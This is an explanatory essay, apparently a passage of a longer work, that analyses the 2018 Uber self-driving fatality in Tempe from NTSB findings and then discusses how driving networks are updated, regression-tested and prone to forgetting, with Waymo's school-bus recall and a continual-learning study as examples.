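On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. A larger network might have labelled her correctly, though there is no way to check this from the public record. The rules for predicting her path and braking did not depend on network size. With different rules, the car could probably have stopped in time despite the wrong labels.

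The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dry road with street lighting, and Herzberg was crossing from the left.

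### What the software detected

The system combined data from a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and a set of cameras. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays still |
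| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer avoid her that way, and it calculated that a collision was imminent. It held back emergency braking for one second, then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

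### Each new label erased her track

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal, meaning the typical behaviour of its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It treated Herzberg the same way whenever it classified her as "other".

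Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then had no way to calculate her speed and direction, since

velocity = (current position − earlier position) / time between them

requires at least two positions.

The NTSB's figures give a rough estimate of what the discarded positions would have shown. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. The adjacent lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. By 2.7 seconds before impact she was about halfway across it, and a straight line through her positions would have led into the car's path.

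The car was then about 50 metres away. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The remaining 8 metres or so left little time for processing, but even a partial slowdown would have given the pedestrian longer to cross.

More parameters could have helped only indirectly, by enabling the network to keep the same label for several seconds, which would have preserved the track. Uber later solved the problem by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changes.

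A programmed rule caused this loss of information, rather than new training, so it was not catastrophic forgetting. The NTSB also did not report that an earlier version of the software had recognized people in her situation.

### No rule for crossing away from a crosswalk

The software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software could still predict a path from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only while it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. Consistently classifying the victim as a pedestrian might therefore have prevented the crash, but doing so only occasionally would have helped little.

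The NTSB is unclear about how this rule relates to the wrong labels. In both documents, it writes at one point that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it treats the label and the path as separate problems and says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. If location did influence the label, the effect would resemble the bias against finding people in unusual positions that Chan and colleagues described, and adding parameters alone would not remove it.

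Uber's engineers had the chance to prepare for pedestrians crossing between junctions. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators' training covered such encounters. The engineers could have added the missing goal for these pedestrians before the crash, as they did afterwards.

### Could a larger network have recognized her?

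The changing labels fit the capacity argument better than anything else in the crash. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and a small network might have trouble representing that combination. But the NTSB's account of the system doesn't give the network's size, describe its training data, or report any test of a larger version.

The way the software combined sensor data, giving some sensors priority over others and favouring recent observations, may also have contributed. The label first changed, from "vehicle" to "other", when the lidar detected her and its label replaced the radar's. She was then about 100 metres away, and distance and darkness are common reasons for missing pedestrians. The commentary *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, which relies on the investigators' preliminary findings, blames the perception system but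 points out that "unknown" is a common label for a first, distant detection. Distance is a poor explanation for the last two changes, which happened when the car was less than 30 metres from her.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have started braking early enough to avoid her. If so, the sensors had captured enough information to identify her, so ambiguous input was not the main problem. But the new version had many changes, and the NTSB does not say which of them corrected the label. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about.

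In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven unnamed current and former members of Uber's self-driving unit. They said the software was immature and had trouble recognizing many kinds of objects or predicting their paths. One developer said, "Perception was broken." They also complained of poor simulation testing and pressure to impress the new chief executive with a smooth ride. Their published remarks don't mention the size of the network.

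### Why the car did not brake

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when preventing a collision required harder braking than the software's normal limits allowed, and it gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard only to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

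Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected an imminent collision. Because the braking force could build up only gradually, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 50 or 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber let the force build up four times as fast. Combining that change with immediate braking, at the same maximum deceleration, would have reduced the impact speed to below 40 km/h. These rough estimates from the NTSB's figures suggest that the braking limits mattered at least as much as the delay.

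The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three the impact speed was below 16 km/h. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in Britain tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

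Enlarging the network would not by itself have changed these braking rules, but weak perception may have been one reason Uber adopted them. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

Several of Business Insider's unnamed sources said that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for physical obstacles. One engineer said that it classified the shadows as moving objects and that cars would stop or call for remote assistance. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said that the cars stopped for actual branches in the road.

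If the insiders were right, mistaking shadows for obstacles may have indirectly made the car less likely to brake for a person. A more accurate network, which might have needed to be larger, would have raised fewer false alarms and given the engineers less reason for the delay. The engineers still chose to rely on the operator to handle the remaining false alarms.

### The operator

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

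A larger network could have prevented the crash only if it had made the help of the operator, Vasquez, unnecessary. If it had merely made fewer mistakes, she might have become less attentive, because people watch an automated system less closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos from the driver-facing cameras.

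The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety practices, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the NTSB recognized that repeated uneventful trips had reduced the operator's vigilance, yet treated Uber's role as only a contributing factor. In 2023 the operator, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

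The NTSB criticized Uber for not adequately managing the risk from its software's known limitations. The agency expected a system in development to misclassify objects, and said Uber should have had other safeguards for when that happened.

### Staying safe with an uncertain label

In Tempe, classification errors (wrong labels) led to a system failure (a wrong action by the vehicle as a whole) because an object's predicted path depended so heavily on its label. Yet the car didn't need to identify Herzberg to avoid her. Braking was the right response to a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian moving into its lane, so Ashby's law didn't require the car to distinguish between them.

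A safer system would keep tracking an object when its label changes and allow for an unknown object continuing to move. The car could then slow gently as soon as the object seemed likely to cross its path, and brake hard if the danger remained. Uber later made changes in this direction. Its updated software used all of an object's earlier positions, could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere, and braked even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.

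Such caution causes unnecessary braking. In an internal email that Business Insider reviewed, Uber's engineers argued that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if other drivers were not paying attention. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

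Tracking also can't replace classification when an object hasn't started to move. A person waiting at the kerb and a lamp post are both stationary, and a car that slowed for every upright object would make very little progress. The car has to classify the person correctly to slow down before they step into the road.

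## How driving networks are updated after deployment

Uber corrected many of the faults behind the Tempe crash by changing its software. Developers of self-driving cars routinely update their software. If a network's weights stay fixed on the road, it can lose a skill only through such an update. The new version may do worse at something the old one did well. For example, after a software release in August 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo traced the fault to a conflict within the software and didn't mention network capacity in its account.

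### What can change between updates

A network with fixed weights gives the same scores for the same input on its first day and after a million kilometres. Waymo seems to keep its weights fixed. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains the driving software in simulation and puts a new version on the road only after a safety check.

Fixed weights can still become outdated. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* reports that about 4 million older Teslas ran the same version of the company's driver-assistance software from early 2025 until an update began to reach them in June 2026. If a new type of scooter had become popular in the meantime, their networks might have failed to recognize it because it was missing from their training data. The networks would have forgotten nothing, so they would have recognized everything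 else as well as before.

Cars can also take in new information without changing any weights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its detailed maps as a kind of memory, which Waymo updates continuously and feeds to the software as an extra input. Waymo can add a new junction to the map without overwriting anything the network has learned. But a map can store only things that stay in one place, so the network still has to recognize pedestrians.

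### From a recorded failure to a new release

Waymo's update cycle begins with a program it calls the Critic, which searches driving records for mistakes. Other programs label the selected data, and Waymo then generates examples of better behaviour, retrains its models, tests them in simulation and reviews their safety before release. A model could lose an old skill at several points in this cycle. This account relies on Waymo's own descriptions, which include no figures on how often an update makes something worse.

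| Step | How the car could lose an old skill | How engineers could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting failures | The new data contains few examples of what the car already does well | Compare the share of each kind of case with the previous training set |
| Labelling | A program gives a rare object the wrong class | Have people check a sample of the labels |
| Retraining | New training overwrites what the network learned before | Run the old and new versions on the same old cases |
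| Distillation | The small network copies the common cases but not the rare ones | Compare it with the large network on each class |
| Connecting the parts | Other software misreads the new network's output | Put the old network back and leave the rest unchanged |

Developers have to be selective about what they collect. Tech Brew quotes Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, as saying that less than 1% of the data from its cars is helpful. But selection changes the share of the training data that each situation makes up. Suppose an archive of 10 million clips includes 2,000 of wheelchair users, or 0.02%. If engineers retrain on a random million clips from the archive plus a million recent failures, none involving a wheelchair, the share drops to 0.01%. In small language models, halving a rare task's share could prevent the model from retaining it.

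The risk in retraining depends on the starting weights and the data. If engineers continue from the old weights and use only new data, the network may forget what it learned before, as in the word-list experiment, where learning the second list erased the first. Joint training, which combines old and new data, prevents that kind of loss, but rare cases still compete with common ones. A network retrained from random weights has nothing to forget, but its different starting values may still make it fail on images that its predecessor got right. Waymo's two posts give neither the mix of old and new data nor the starting point, so outsiders can't tell which risk applies.

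An update can also cause problems when both the new network and the old software around it work as intended. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studied systems in which a perception network passes lists of numbers, instead of readable labels, to the networks that plan the driving. Suppose the first number stood for "pedestrian" and the second for "tree", and retraining swaps them. The new perception network may be more accurate, but the planner will brake for trees and not for pedestrians. Developers can retrain or fine-tune the planner to fit the new numbers, or they can leave the planner unchanged and add a small layer that translates the new numbers into the old form, which is called stitching.

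### Large networks for training, small ones for driving

Waymo says its large "teacher" models are too big to run on its cars in real time, so it distils them into smaller "student" models that can. It claims that the students retain the teachers' superior performance and improve as the teachers grow. Neither post gives the teachers' or students' parameter counts, or compares the two on rare cases. Good overall performance could hide worse performance on those cases, as with the pruned image classifiers.

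Tesla has to fit its software to two generations of computer, Hardware 3 and the newer Hardware 4. According to the notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 ‘Lite’ Release Notes* (2026), Tesla distilled its Hardware 4 software into a version for the older cars. The notes don't give network sizes, but EVwire quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that Hardware 3 has only about 15% of Hardware 4's effective memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second.

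Bandwidth can limit a network's size even if the memory has room for more weights. If the processor has to read every weight once for each camera frame, then

largest number of weights = bandwidth / (frames per second × bytes per weight).

At the same frame rate and precision, a network with 15% of the bandwidth can have 15% as many weights, so a network of 1 billion weights would have to shrink to 150 million. This is a rough estimate, because Tesla could also store each weight in fewer bits, process fewer frames per second, or reuse weights already in the processor.

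Tesla claims that the distilled version responds better to pedestrians and has fewer unnecessary slowdowns than the software it replaced. If this is true, something other than capacity limited the old version, since both run on the same computer. Tesla published no measurements with the notes. Finding out how much the smaller computer reduces performance would require comparing the two hardware versions on rare cases, and the notes include no such comparison. Electrek points out that drivers must still supervise the system.

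Waymo also uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so a faster network handles immediate reactions. This may leave the fast network with fewer rare cases to learn, but it still has to learn those where the car has no time to wait for the slower model, such as a child stepping out from behind a bin.

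### Regression tests

In a regression test, engineers run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for any that got worse. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the rate of such flips among the cases that the old version got right:

negative flip rate = (old right, new wrong) / (old right).

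Suppose the old version handles 9,500 of 10,000 test scenes correctly. The new one fixes 250 of the 500 errors but fails on 150 scenes the old one handled correctly. It handles 9,600 scenes correctly, an improvement of one percentage point, with a negative flip rate of 150/9,500, or 1.6%. If most of those 150 scenes show children near parked cars, engineers should not release the new version.

The paper looked for warning signs that would predict which answers a language model would get wrong after an update, and found none that worked in general. If the same is true of driving networks, engineers must rerun the old cases to find out which ones the updated network gets wrong.

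Adding a class to a network is especially likely to cause flips, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers. An old network might score a person on a scooter 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "cyclist". Adding "scooter rider" as a third class takes part of the score from both, and the gap between those two scores may shrink or reverse. Training can protect the gap for old classes, but the network may then learn the new ones less well. This resembles the trade-off between English and Spanish in the saturated language model, but it can also arise in a network with spare capacity, because similar classes compete for the same examples.

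Regression tests have trouble with rare failures. If an update makes the car fail in a fraction f of the scenes of some type, and engineers test n independent scenes of that type, then

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a network fails in 1% of scenes of a certain kind, testing it on 20 of them gives an 18% chance of finding the problem, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Few archives contain 300 recordings of something as rare as a person in a bear costume, so developers create more scenes in simulation. Waymo says that replaying recordings isn't enough, because the other road users in a recording don't react when the new version brakes or swerves, whereas those in its simulator do.

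Even a very large test could miss a flaw that the driving software shares with the systems used to test it. Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model fails to represent some rare hazard, the car might mishandle it, the simulator might never produce it, and the Critic might not detect the error. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic its software risks "grading its own homework". Waymo also uses human judgment, and a separate safety system in the car checks every planned path before the car follows it.

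### A release that made cars pass school buses

In Texas and other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

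Waymo's software had long included a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. According to Waymo, this behaviour appeared only with that release.

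The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing about two months after the wide release. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its tests before the release evidently did not prevent the problem.

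The update made the cars worse at something they had done before, but the filing doesn't describe forgetting. The cars had stopped for the bus, so they must have recognized it. The correction made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. As in Tempe, the fault was in how the software used its perceptions. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network, so interference is possible, but nothing in the filing suggests it.

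The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's correction was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. An engineer who counted only the violations might have attributed this one to the same software fault.

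No developer appears to have published a case in which retraining made a deployed driving network stop recognizing something. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers have little reason to publish faults they catch before release. The public learned of the school-bus fault because it led to traffic violations and a recall.

### Learning eight traffic scenes in sequence

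In *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this kind of forgetting in a driving network trained to predict where a vehicle would be in three seconds. The network received a map and one second of recorded movement from nearby vehicles. The data came from drones filming traffic in three countries. The researchers trained it on data from eight locations, one after another: three intersections, three roundabouts and two places where lanes merge.

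They compared plain sequential training with joint training on all eight locations and with several forms of replay. One of their measures was the miss rate, the share of predicted positions that fell too far from the true one. The limit was 1 metre to the side and, depending on the vehicle's speed, 1 to 2 metres along its path. They measured forgetting as

average over earlier locations of (error now − error just after learning that location).

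With plain training, the network kept getting worse at earlier locations as it learned new ones. In one example, a vehicle was circling a roundabout in the inner lane. The network predicted its position well after learning five locations, but after eight it wrongly predicted that the vehicle would leave at the next exit. A car relying on that prediction might pull out in front of the vehicle.

Joint training gave the lowest errors, which suggests that the order of training was the main cause of the forgetting. Li and colleagues did not vary the network's size, so their results can't show whether a larger network would have forgotten less.

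All the replay methods helped, but the researchers' own method, Dual-LS, was the most effective, reducing forgetting by up to 74%. For example, if plain training had raised the miss rate on earlier locations by 15 percentage points, a 74% reduction would leave a rise of about 4 points. On the first location, Dual-LS closely matched joint training while using 94% less memory for stored data.

Dual-LS keeps a small store of old examples, 1,000 in the main experiment, and chooses them in two ways. One is to pick at random, with every example seen so far having an equal chance of being stored. The other is to favor examples whose updates would push the weights in directions unlike those of the examples already stored. Dual-LS also keeps two averaged copies of the network, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. For each stored example, it penalizes the network for moving away from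 the prediction of whichever copy predicts better.

Random selection alone would often leave out rare hazards. If a car has seen a million examples and stores 1,000 of them at random, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stored. A hazard that appeared in 100 examples has only about a 10% chance of being in the store. Choosing unusual examples should improve those odds, but the study measured average errors over whole locations and didn't test individual hazards.

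The researchers also set stricter limits than a large developer faces. Their network saw each new example only once and could revisit only the small store. Waymo describes its data in exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and can return to old recordings whenever it retrains. The study therefore shows what happens when a developer trains on new traffic data without enough of the old data, which is a risk for companies that can't afford to keep or reprocess everything.

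### When forgetting may be the right choice

Some researchers don't regard forgetting as a fault, though they accept that a network is far smaller than its world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this premise the big world hypothesis in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An agent here is any system that observes and acts, such as a driving program. If it can't fit the workings of its world into its weights, it has to choose what to keep and what to drop as conditions change. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues likewise argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that a good agent must take in, retain and discard the right information.

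Updating a driving network after deployment can help when a car moves, for example from Phoenix to Minneapolis. If the network has the capacity to handle either dust storms or snow well, but not both, that capacity is better used for dust storms in Phoenix and for snow in Minneapolis. A network that is never updated would still use it for dust storms during a Minnesota winter.

A larger network might hold both, but in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski and colleagues try to show that limited capacity remains a problem at any size, even with better hardware. They consider the explicit limits placed on the agent in earlier versions of the theory somewhat arbitrary, so they model the agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also contains its environment. They prove that such an agent is always limited,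 because its situation is equivalent to seeing only part of a world with infinitely many states. They propose maximizing "interactivity", a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions.

The proof concerns formal programs and the test used an artificial problem, so neither shows that a car must forget any particular thing. As with Ashby's law, even an infinite world can require only a few different responses. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on the same picture of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained on enough varied simulations could handle the real world without constantly relearning it.

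Ed Olson, the chief executive of May Mobility, another self-driving company, takes a position between the two in his interview with Tech Brew. He agrees that new situations never stop coming, and says that trying to collect them all "doesn't work very well". His answer is a system that reasons about how people behave, as a new 16-year-old driver can, which he says needs far less data. Such a general rule takes up less capacity than a list of cases, though Olson offers no measurements and has a product to sell.

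The rarest driving situations may be the most important for a network to remember how to handle. Suppose a network has room for only one of two skills. Over a million kilometres, the first prevents 10,000 needless slowdowns and the second prevents one fatal crash. If a fatal crash is a million times as bad as a needless slowdown, the second skill prevents 100 times as much harm. Training that counts all errors equally would still keep the first, because it prevents 10,000 times as many errors.

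Relearning is also a poor remedy when the first mistake may kill someone. A car that adapted continuously might encounter almost no school buses during a ten-week summer holiday and gradually stop waiting for them. It would then have to relearn this in the first week of term, with children on the road. Learning while driving would also undermine regression tests, because each car's network would soon differ from the one engineers had tested and from those in other cars.

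Retraining offline lets developers adapt the network to a changing world without these risks. They can deliberately drop a road layout that no longer exists, keep school buses in the training data all summer, and refuse to release a version that fails on them. The test scenes are stored on disk, so they don't use any network capacity. But if the network on the car is saturated, the tests can only detect that a skill has been lost. To restore it, the developer will have to give up another skill or fit a computer that can run a larger network.
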